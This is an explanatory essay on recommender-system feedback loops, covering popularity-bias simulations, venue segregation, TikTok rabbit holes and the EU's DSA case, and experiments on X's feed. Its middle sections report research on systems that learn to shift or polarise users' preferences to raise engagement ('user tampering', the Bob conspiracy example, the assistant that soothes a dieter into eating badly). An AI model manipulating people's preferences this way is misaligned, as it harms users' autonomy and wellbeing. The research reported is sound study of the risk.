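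The average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round under all three algorithms tested. For example, if 1,000 ratings are for films with an average popularity of 100, and 100 new ratings are for recommended films with an average of 120, the overall average rises to 101.8. The next round of recommendations then starts from that higher average.

Women's recorded tastes moved further from their starting point than men's, and towards the original average of all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Mansoury and colleagues stress that only the system's record of these tastes had changed. The simulated women could not resist the recommendations, because they chose films by rank, regardless of whether the films resembled ones they had liked. The study therefore shows how a majority's ratings can enter a minority's profiles, but it can't show how often real women would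 accept the recommendations.

### Two years of shopping and listening

A newer study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), uses records of what people bought and played instead of ratings. It simulates two years of choices based on data from 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, using eight algorithms, each retrained monthly. The study varies the adoption rate, which is the chance that a simulated person picks from the system's 20 suggestions instead of choosing independently.

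The Gini coefficient measures inequality in sales. It is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. Amazon sales generally became more concentrated as adoption of recommendations rose. Under one algorithm, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did. With that algorithm, coffee sold 36 per cent more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets sold 86 per cent less. On Last.fm the changes were much smaller, and one algorithm brought new listeners to obscure artists.

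The results for individuals are harder to interpret. By the end of the simulation, Last.fm users who followed more recommendations had spread their listening more evenly than those who followed fewer, and some Amazon results showed the same pattern. But however often people followed recommendations, each person's choices became less even over the months. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual variety is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

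The second conclusion is doubtful because individual choices also narrowed at an adoption rate of zero, when no recommendation could have affected them. That narrowing must come from the measure itself or from the rules by which simulated people choose for themselves, which favour popular items and past choices. Comparing different adoption rates isolates the effect of recommendations better, and on Last.fm listening was more even at higher adoption rates. This didn't always mean that people explored new artists, since under one algorithm they mostly redistributed their plays among artists they already knew.

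### Restaurants in four American cities

When someone follows a recommendation to a physical place, it also changes whom other people meet. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) simulated this in the areas around Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. The study used six months of phone location records from 2016 and 2017 and selected 4,000 residents in each area (8,000 in Chicago), with equal numbers from four income groups.

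The simulated residents kept their real schedules, but on every trip for food they went to one of 20 venues the system suggested within a realistic distance. Each venue had a weekly limit on visits. For about three years, the system retrained every week on the previous four months of visits. In a control version, it trained only once.

With retraining, 21 to 71 per cent of venues ended up with no visits from simulated residents, depending on the algorithm, compared with 5 to 30 per cent without it. Retraining accounted for more than half of the loss in every area. A venue with no recent visits dropped out of the recommendations, as gardening did in the app that always showed the leader. Venues in quieter neighbourhoods were most at risk, and those in poorer neighbourhoods were at somewhat higher risk than others.

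To measure segregation, the researchers calculated how unevenly each person's time at venues was spread across the four income groups of the people there. The score is 0 for an even split and 1 if a person meets only one group. Somebody who spends half the time among one group and divides the rest equally among the other three scores 0.33. These are the results for Boston, where the score for people's real visits was 0.291:

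| What the algorithm recommends | Accuracy on past visits | Segregation | Venues with no visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the person already visits most | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% |
| Places that share visitors with those | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% |
| Places visited by similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% |
| Places where people usually go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% |

The most accurate algorithm left people 15 to 21 per cent more segregated than they really were, depending on the area. It predicts well because people return to familiar places, and recommending those places keeps them returning. The two least accurate algorithms mixed people more but sent them to the same venues, which left many other venues empty. The second most accurate algorithm is nearly as accurate as the first and does better on both segregation and the spread of visits across venues, but a company that chose by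 accuracy alone would not pick it.

These figures assume that people follow the recommendations on every food trip, which nobody does. In Boston, the algorithms ranked in the same order by segregation when people followed only some of the recommendations. A "lost" venue may still have plenty of customers, because the count includes only simulated people.

### Creators learn what ranking rewards

Unlike the restaurants in this simulation, online creators change what they make to win more recommendations, which starts a second loop. Someone who posts both calm and alarming videos may see that the alarming ones get more views and make more of them. Feeds then have fewer calm videos to choose from, and the next model is trained on reactions to this new supply.

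Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking by engagement teaches people what spreads and gradually changes the information available to everyone. The article is a commentary and does not measure this effect, but there are signs of the mechanism. Facebook users who posted full stops as comments to push posts up the feed had evidently learned that comments improved a post's ranking. Chaney and colleagues note that Amazon and Netflix already use data on customers' behaviour when producing new content.

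Ordinary experiments could easily miss this loop. If a platform gives half its users a new ranking for three months, both halves still choose from posts by the same creators. Any change in what creators make reaches both groups, so comparing them won't reveal it.

### What simulations can establish

Simulations let researchers change one thing at a time. Chaney et al. and Weng et al. could run the same algorithm with and without retraining and attribute the difference to the feedback loop. Outsiders can rarely do this on a real platform, and a company would have to wait years for the result. Weng et al. argue that platforms should run such simulations before releasing an algorithm, because the usual accuracy tests use past behaviour and can't detect effects that build up later.

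A simulation can't measure how strong a feedback loop is in real life, because its results depend on the rules its makers chose for human behaviour. Most of the evidence suggests that loops tend to make popular items more popular. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, reports the same pattern across several earlier simulations. Findings about individuals are less consistent. Some simulations find that each person's choices become more varied while the choices of the whole population become less so. According to Weng and colleagues, a randomised experiment on Spotify found the reverse. Field experiments involve real listeners but are usually too short to show what happens after many rounds of retraining.

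### Exploration

Exploration means showing some items in order to learn about them, even when the system doesn't expect them to do best. For example, X has a rule that lifts little-seen posts by small accounts to around fifteenth place.

Suppose the app used to show only the leading topic, cooking, but now gives gardening 10 per cent of the videos, and Maria clicks on 30 per cent of each. After 1,000 videos, cooking has 270 clicks from 900 showings and gardening has 30 from 100. Cooking still has nine times as many clicks, but the click rates are equal. Exploration provides the gardening showings that were missing, but the app benefits only if it divides each topic's clicks by its showings.

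Video services already collect data in this way. For the public dataset KuaiRand, the service sometimes replaced one video in a person's list with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (2026) analyses nearly 900,000 of these insertions, but notes that the data can't be used to measure position effects because they omit the video's place in the list. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as films or series, in place of randomly chosen others, so the researchers could measure how much the recommendations themselves changed viewing.

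Exploration makes a recommendation worse whenever it replaces an item the person would have preferred. Krauth and colleagues point out that completely random recommendations would break the loop but make the product useless. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, exploration usually slows the drift to extreme interests, but it can also speed up the drift by helping the system find the items that reinforce themselves fastest.

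Weng and colleagues tested a gentler approach, which gives each venue a bonus that shrinks as more residents visit it. In Boston, this cut the number of unvisited venues by 54 to 75 per cent while reducing accuracy by less than 15 per cent. Segregation also fell under three of the four algorithms. Another method, which matched each person's recommendations to their past share of less popular places, had almost no effect because most people had visited few such places.

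### Adjusting for the system's own influence

Causal adjustment is meant to remove a feedback loop's effects during training, with fewer experiments on users. It is used to estimate how people would react to an item if the system showed it regardless of their past behaviour.

Krauth and colleagues give the example of two people who both like drama, though one also likes horror and the other science fiction. If the system happens to recommend drama to both, they rate it highly and get more drama, so the system never learns how their tastes differ. Their method uses the fact that old ratings affect new recommendations only through the system's predictions. The company has those predictions, so it can calculate how likely each recommendation was and weight each rating accordingly. In simulations, this method predicted ratings better than earlier corrections did, and it made recommendations more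 varied in cases where the loop had made them more uniform.

The guarantee fails if old ratings influence recommendations by another route, for instance if editors promote last month's favourites by hand. The company also has to record what the system recommended, which Chaney and colleagues urge as a minimum. In their preliminary test, weighting the data raised the value people got and reduced the excess overlap between them.

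None of these methods reveals why someone reacted to an item. If a cooking clip played to the end because Maria had fallen asleep, the app can correctly weight the event for exposure and still record it as a sign that she likes cooking.

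## When the system changes what people want

In the urn example, the app's record of Maria drifted towards one topic while her tastes stayed the same. But her tastes may change too. Someone who sees a hundred gardening videos may come to love gardening, and the app's record will then be accurate about a taste the app helped to create. This is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants rather than in the system's estimate of it.

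A feed that fills up with gardening therefore has three possible explanations:

- The system learned a taste the person already had.
- The system narrowed what it shows, although the person would have clicked on other topics just as often.
- The person's taste changed.

The ordinary log may show only more gardening videos and more clicks on them. Inserting a few videos at random, as in the exploration experiments, can help to separate the explanations. These click rates on randomly inserted videos are invented:

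| What happened | Gardening, January | Gardening, June | Other topics, both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| System learned a taste | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| System narrowed the feed | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Person's taste changed | 10% | 30% | 10% |

### Two users with the same history

Clicks can mislead when people click for different reasons. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other recognised friends in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, but only the first student is likely to want an article about national politics next.

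Suppose that Omar and Nina have identical records for a year, including their clicks on random videos. Omar has always liked gardening. Nina first clicked on gardening videos out of boredom and came to like gardening after months of watching them. Nothing in the log shows that the app detected an existing interest in Omar's case and created a new one in Nina's.

Information from outside the app's log might show whether a user's interest existed before they joined. Omar may have bought seeds before joining, or said in a survey on his first day that he liked gardening. But even if a survey showed that Nina's taste had changed, it wouldn't show that the app changed it, since she might have moved to a house with a garden. Nobody can observe the year Nina would have had with a different feed, so researchers can only estimate an average effect by randomly assigning many people to different feeds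 and comparing them afterwards.

### Why training might favour changing people

Some researchers argue that a recommender system could have an incentive to change its users, even if nobody at the company intends it. An incentive here just means that changing users would raise the score the system gets in training. The argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards the system for engagement over a long period, and gives earlier recommendations credit for later engagement.
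2. What the system shows affects what people later want.
3. People with certain tastes produce more engagement, perhaps because they are more predictable or because there is more content for them.
4. The system has enough data and capacity to discover the connection.

If all four hold, recommendations that move people towards those tastes earn higher scores, so training makes them more common.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues give a small example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one scores −100 by his own judgement. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises the total over three or more steps will therefore convert Bob, although he objected at the start. The paper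 also proves that, in simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences, influencing the person becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead, if the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it.

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would raise performance, "revealed" if the training method would tend to find it given enough training, and "pursued" if the system does it. A system trained only on immediate results may never find a strategy whose benefits come later, so the incentive stays hidden.

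"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" tests how reliably the incentive to influence future conditions stays hidden from a learner. It uses a game in which cooperating lowers a learner's score by half a point now but raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round should refuse to cooperate, and ordinary training produced that behaviour. But when many learners were trained in parallel and the worst fifth were regularly replaced with copies of the best fifth, they often cooperated. Learners that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores when compared, so the selection favoured cooperation even though each learner's own training did not reward it.

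In a toy news service, the same kind of selection made predictions more accurate, but simulated readers' interests also changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't find the strategy. As in other simulations, the researchers chose how strongly recommendations influenced the simulated readers.

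### A system that polarises its users first

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a system learns to change a person's opinions in order to increase later engagement. They test for this by comparing the system's behaviour with what the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't affect preferences. Any difference counts as tampering. The test is precise, but an outsider can't run it on a real platform, because nobody can train a system on people whose preferences don't respond to recommendations.

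In the researchers' simulation, a system made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Based on earlier studies of social media, the researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side would make users on the left and right more likely to click on articles from their own side. The system used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.

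With left-wing users, the system learned to proceed in three stages. It spent most of the first quarter finding out their politics, then recommended mainly right-wing articles, and in the second half switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist's opinions couldn't change in this simulation, and the system recommended what that user already liked.

A rough calculation shows how the middle stage can increase total clicks. One simulated user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Suppose that seeing eight right-wing articles raises the 40 per cent to 60 (an invented figure). Showing those eight instead of left-wing articles loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks, but the next 15 left-wing articles gain 15 × 0.2 = 3, a net gain of 0.6.

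The benefit was also small in the actual simulation. A crude strategy of recommending at random for ten rounds and then sticking with the most successful source earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy although a safer one was nearly as good. However, with unlimited practice in a small, tidy simulation, Q-learning can find a tiny advantage that might be undetectable in a real platform's data.

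### Predicting a shift before it happens

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose checking how a new system would influence users' preferences before releasing it. Their method learns from old logs how people's choices change after different recommendations, then simulates the same people using the new system. It compares the resulting preferences with the users' original preferences and with those they would have developed from seeing random recommendations.

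In their test, simulated users made more consistent choices when they had certain tastes, so a system could gain engagement by moving people towards those tastes. The table scores the items people chose under three versions of the system:

| Version | By users' preferences at the time | By their original preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
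| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the long-term version were the most engaged, but the items they chose were worth nothing by their original preferences. A company that looked only at engagement would consider this version a success. The penalty greatly reduced the shift in preferences, but it also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

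The researchers deliberately chose conditions in which a long-term system would act on the incentive, and they warn that real settings may differ. Random recommendations are also an odd stand-in for having no recommender system, since people normally choose what to read or watch with help from friends, shops and critics.

### Which systems meet the premises

Many feeds probably don't meet the first premise. A ranking formula like X's adds up the predicted reactions to each post, and doesn't score a post on what the viewer might want next month. The argument applies more directly to reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise reward over a series of actions. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper names YouTube and Meta among the companies that have worked on using reinforcement learning for recommendations. A chatbot trained on the outcome of whole conversations could also meet the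 premise, and might learn to target the users who are easiest to influence.

The time horizon a system is optimised for isn't always obvious. A company might train each model on immediate clicks but keep whichever version brings the most activity over several months. This resembles the selection in Krueger and colleagues' game, and could favour models that change people even though no single model learned to plan ahead.

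Short-horizon systems can also change people without any long-term incentive. In the table above, the version that maximised immediate engagement still moved users away from their original preferences, though less than the long-term version did. Some harmful influence also increases engagement immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, and only a system optimised over a longer horizon will account for that loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also gives a system more time to benefit from changing its users, so neither a short nor a long horizon is safe in every case.

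### Facebook's model of preference amplification

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Facebook and Harvard studied a related process that needs no planning. They modelled a person who comes to like a recommended item slightly more if it already suits them, and slightly less if it doesn't. The system in the model uses matrix factorisation, so a reaction to one item also changes its predictions for similar items.

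For an item with score s, the system predicts a chance of liking equal to 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The person's true chance is a little more extreme:

true chance = predicted chance + γ × α × r(s)

- γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily the person's preferences shift.
- α is the distance from the prediction to certainty: 1 minus the predicted chance when s is positive, and the predicted chance itself when s is negative.
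- r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²) sets the direction and strength of the shift. It is strongest when s is about 0.7 in either direction, and fades as opinions become firm.

If s is 0.7 and γ is 0.5, the system predicts a 67 per cent chance, but the true chance is 83 per cent. When training raises the prediction to 83 per cent, the true chance rises to 86 per cent. The system keeps correcting its prediction, but the person's taste keeps changing too, so the prediction stays slightly too low.

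The paper proves that, if the items differ in enough ways, this process settles only when the system scores every item at zero. From any other starting point, the list of numbers representing the user moves further from zero at every step. In simulations, the chance of a positive reaction approached 100 per cent for liked items and zero for disliked ones. When a simulated user was inclined towards a rare type of content, the chance of the system recommending it kept rising, even if it made up only 0.1 per cent of all items.

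The assumption behind this result is stronger than it looks. In the model, a person's true taste depends only on the system's current score and is always more extreme than that score. The model leaves out other influences on taste, such as boredom or a friend's opinion. The proof shows that even a slight tendency of this kind can grow without limit if nothing opposes it, but it doesn't establish whether real people have the tendency.

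The researchers also ran a live test on Facebook's video recommendations. They looked for users who had watched a lot of videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. These videos had made up more than 25 per cent of the users' viewing, on average, over a week. For 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, users in the first group saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent.

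The researchers tested the remedy but didn't measure whether users' tastes had changed. If these users had really come to prefer borderline videos, showing them fewer might have reduced their activity. The increase in activity fits at least as well with the system having overestimated their interest. Facebook allows for this possibility in its own summary of the research, where it asks what happens when a system amplifies interactions that don't capture a user's true preferences.

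### Experiments on political attitudes

Field experiments can test the second premise, that recommendations change people. Most of the large experiments have measured political attitudes, so they provide little evidence about whether a feed can change other preferences, such as how much someone likes gardening.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of video recommendations, a set of four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the design of three of them in detail. The researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Each participant started with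 one video and then chose from four recommendations at a time, watching up to five videos in total. One recommendation system mostly suggested videos with the same political slant as the last one watched, and the other offered an equal mix of both sides.

The slanted version changed what people chose to watch and how long they stayed, but it hardly changed their opinions. Participants had watched for an average of 23 minutes before the final survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The small change in opinions is good evidence that a single run of slanted recommendations doesn't turn most people into extremists. Liu and colleagues point out that the design can't rule out effects from long-term exposure or on especially susceptible people, who are also the main concern with mental-health content.

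In the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, academics working with Meta also measured users' political attitudes during the American election. The chronological feeds noticeably changed the political content users saw, but the researchers detected no effect on users' attitudes or polarisation. For several years this was the best evidence that ranking has little political influence.

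Changing how prominently a feed shows particular kinds of posts has had a clearer effect. The X experiment on hostile political posts, mentioned earlier, lasted ten days and appeared in *Science* in 2025. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), the preprint, describes how the researchers used a language model to identify these posts and moved them up or down the feed in real time. This changed people's feelings about the opposing party, and seeing more of the posts also immediately made people sadder and angrier. Because the researchers designed this ranking themselves, the result shows that a feed can have these effects, but not whether X's own ranking does.

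### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the company's actual ranking. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

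The table gives the effects in standard deviations, the unit used earlier for the Twitter study:

| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative opinions on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Party identity and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.19 | −0.01 |

The three increases from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. None of the effects of switching the algorithm off is significant at the usual level. One of the researchers told PsyPost, in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), that the effects on opinions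 are small by conventional standards, but that they emerged in only seven weeks and people have used such feeds for years.

The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. News accounts supplied 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feeds and 11 per cent in the algorithmic ones. Conservative posts rose from 15 to 17 per cent.

New follows may explain why switching off the algorithmic feed had no effect. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. Posts by conservative accounts would have been 60 per cent more common in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched, so the algorithm had changed what people would see without it.

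Gauthier and colleagues conclude that initial exposure to the algorithmic feed has persistent effects, but they didn't directly measure whether the change in opinions lasted after people left the feed. They surveyed people once before the seven weeks and once at the end, and didn't follow up later with those who had switched the algorithm on. They infer persistence from the new accounts people followed and from the lack of any reversal among long-standing users of the algorithm.

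The inference is plausible, but people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who keep the default, perhaps in how much control they want, and may respond differently to the same posts. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, though they acknowledge that they can't rule out unrecorded ones. The comparison for switching the algorithmic feed on included only about 1,200 people, and the data on whom they followed covered fewer than half of those. The effects on opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

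The experiment supports the premise that a feed can change people, but it doesn't show that X's system learned to change them because doing so increased engagement. The shift could be a side effect of promoting posts that get more reactions.

### Short null results and lasting effects

These findings can be reconciled. Suppose that a few weeks of an algorithmic feed lead people to follow new accounts, which move their opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, and that they then keep following those accounts. An experiment that switches the algorithm on for new users will find that difference, but one that switches it off for long-standing users will find none, because people in both the treatment and control groups have already changed. The Meta researchers ran only the second kind of experiment, so their null result is equally compatible with an effect that happened years before and with no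 effect at all.

A short experiment may also miss a slow change. If the shift on X had built up evenly over 50 days, each day would have contributed about 0.0024 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take more than two million people in each group. A session on Liu and colleagues' website might well have had a larger effect than an ordinary day on X, because every video was about the same issue. Even so, ruling out a large effect from one session does not show what a thousand sessions would do.

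The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues change faster than party identity, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. This would explain why the same seven weeks affected views on Ukraine but not party loyalty.

A better test would randomly assign new users to different feeds when they join, follow them for a year or more, then give everyone the same feed and survey them again. Platforms could do this far more easily than outsiders.

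### When a changed taste is a harm

People change each other's tastes all the time, and doing so is part of a teacher's job. Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. The difficulty is deciding whether a person's judgement from before or after the change should count when the two conflict.

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. Over the following months the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her does. She ends up eating badly and feeling content. This example comes from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, which compares eight possible answers. The main ones are these:

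- *Her original preferences count.* The assistant has wronged her. But this rule would also hold people to views they had outgrown for good reasons.
- *Her final preferences count.* She is content, so there is no harm. But a system that follows this rule can do anything to people as long as they approve afterwards.
- *Her preferences at each moment count.* This respects the person living through that moment, but it is also the rule by which converting Bob to conspiracy theories paid off.
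- *The preferences she would have had without the system count.* This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but gives the system no credit for helping her to improve on them.
- *An ideal set of preferences counts.* Somebody then has to decide what the ideal is.
- *Every version of her must find the result at least as good as having no system.* This protects her best, but often the only thing a system may then do is nothing.

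A system that tries to serve someone's original preferences can still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. If an assistant helped him become one, he would come to wish it hadn't.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight answers either reward some undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They also point out that the scores in such an example can't show whether a change in what someone wants is good or bad. If Bob had hated his first exercise class and loved the rest, the scores could be the same, and many people would call the change an improvement.

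This suggests that how a change happens matters as well as the result. Someone who signs up for a language course or therapy has asked to be changed, and can usually tell what the teacher or therapist is trying to do. The X users in the experiment are a harder case. They chose to follow the activists and could stop at any time, but they chose from what the algorithm showed them and had no easy way to know what it had left out.

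## Repeated exposure to harmful content

A rabbit hole is a run of recommendations that grows more concentrated on one theme as the user interacts with it. Isola (2026) adds in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the content sometimes also becomes more extreme. These two changes can happen separately. Dieting videos could rise from 5 per cent of a teenager's feed to 45 per cent without becoming more extreme, or they could stay at 5 per cent but change from salad recipes to starvation diets.

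Concentration can look like escalation to the teenager. Suppose one in ten dieting videos is dangerous, regardless of how many the feed shows. Out of 200 videos, the first feed contains ten about dieting, one of them dangerous. The concentrated feed contains 90, nine of them dangerous, although the proportion of dieting videos that are dangerous is the same.

### How lingering fills a feed

Mental health experts cite streams of breakup videos as an example of platforms failing to protect users, according to The Star's *The breakup loop* (2026). Suppose Sam has just been through a breakup and lingers on a sad video. The app logs the extra viewing time as interest and shows Sam similar videos, and Sam lingers on those too.

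An invented rule, much simpler than TikTok's, shows how quickly sad videos can build up in a feed. Each day, their share of the feed equals their share of Sam's viewing time the day before. Sam watches each sad video for 20 seconds and every other video for 5. On the first day, 5 videos in 100 are sad. Sam spends 100 seconds on those and 475 on the other 95, so sad videos make up 100/575, or 17 per cent, of the next day's feed.

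| Day | Sad videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 93% |

The ratio of sad videos to others grows each day by a factor of 20/5, or 4. If the videos make Sam feel worse and lingering time rises to 30 seconds, the factor becomes 30/5, or 6.

Suppose that by the fifth day Sam feels better and watches every video for 5 seconds. Sad videos stay at 93 per cent of the feed, because the rule changes the mixture only when watch times differ. To reduce that share, Sam has to watch sad videos for less time than the others. If Sam watches each sad video for 2 seconds, the share takes six days to return to about 5 per cent.

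The feedback loop runs the same way whether Sam lingered out of distress or was looking for comfort and found it. The app mis-attributed the signal only in the first case, by treating distress as interest.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaks it. The Commission's summary, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

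Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the press release at length. When somebody repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the Commission says, the algorithm treats this as "positive signs of interest". It alleges two failures:

- *Risk assessment.* TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes.
- *Mitigation.* TikTok's safeguards are not "proportionate, reasonable and effective". Its attempts to vary the feed don't reduce similar videos enough. Pressing "not interested" may not change the feed either, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's request.

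The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and to stop using viewing time to choose videos. It also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm.

The alleged harm comes from repetition. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". They examined some 20,000 videos and brought in specialists in mental health and the design of such systems. Officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests, which also prevents outside researchers from checking them.

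TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The finding is not final. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the procedure has no fixed deadline, and that the Commission describes TikTok as cooperative so far and says it wants a solution more than a fine.

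The European Commission's investigation of TikTok began more than two years ago, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). In February 2026 it had already produced a separate preliminary finding about features such as autoplay and infinite scroll (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission is also investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

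### What TikTok told the regulator

In its 2025 DSA risk assessment, which Isola examines, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations may narrow what people see and that repeatedly viewing "Concentrated Content" may harm their well-being, even when every video follows the rules. Its main safeguard is dispersion, software that avoids showing a series of similar videos on themes that may become a problem when repeated.

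The evidence that dispersion works is weak. TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, citing among other things how many videos it removed for breaking its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether a user still gets five similar videos in a row. TikTok also gives a single rating to a broad category that includes extended use, social comparison and concentrated content, and doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates, so Isola finds it hard to tell how the company judged the risk from rabbit holes.

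These gaps support the Commission's first allegation more directly than its second. A company can assess a risk badly and still have effective safeguards, and only tests of the feed can show whether the safeguards work.

### Automated accounts that watch one topic

The simplest way to test a feed from outside the company is to create an account, have software watch videos by a fixed rule, and record what the feed shows next. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in TikTok's phone app. Each test account searched for a topic, watched 25 videos from the results, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. A comparison account skipped everything.

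| Share of the 200 videos on the topic | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account that watched the topic | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Account that skipped everything | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

This concentration is rapid but well short of 93 per cent, so TikTok's feed seems to limit repetition in some way that the invented rule does not.

The researchers then copied an account's viewing history to new accounts by replaying its network traffic to TikTok, so they could test different behaviour on accounts with the same history. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that pressed "not interested". The last figure was about the same as for a feed with no personalisation.

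These accounts watched each cooking video before pressing the button, so the button outweighed the viewing time. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's claim that TikTok gives viewing time the most weight. Both may be true if the button's effect fades, as officials say, because each account went through only 200 videos, which may be too few to show the fading. The accounts also pressed the button for every cooking video they detected, which few people would do, especially as it is in the share menu or appears after a long press on the video. Across all three topics, the button worked better than skipping in 10 of 15 runs and no better in the other five.

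In a third stage, some accounts that had been skipping a topic started watching it again. In 11 of 15 runs, they soon got significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, and found it less often when accounts had used "not interested". The term fits someone who is trying to stop gambling, but someone who has got over a dislike of cooking would want the feed to respond this way. The viewing record looks the same for both people.

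### Searching for help and searching in distress

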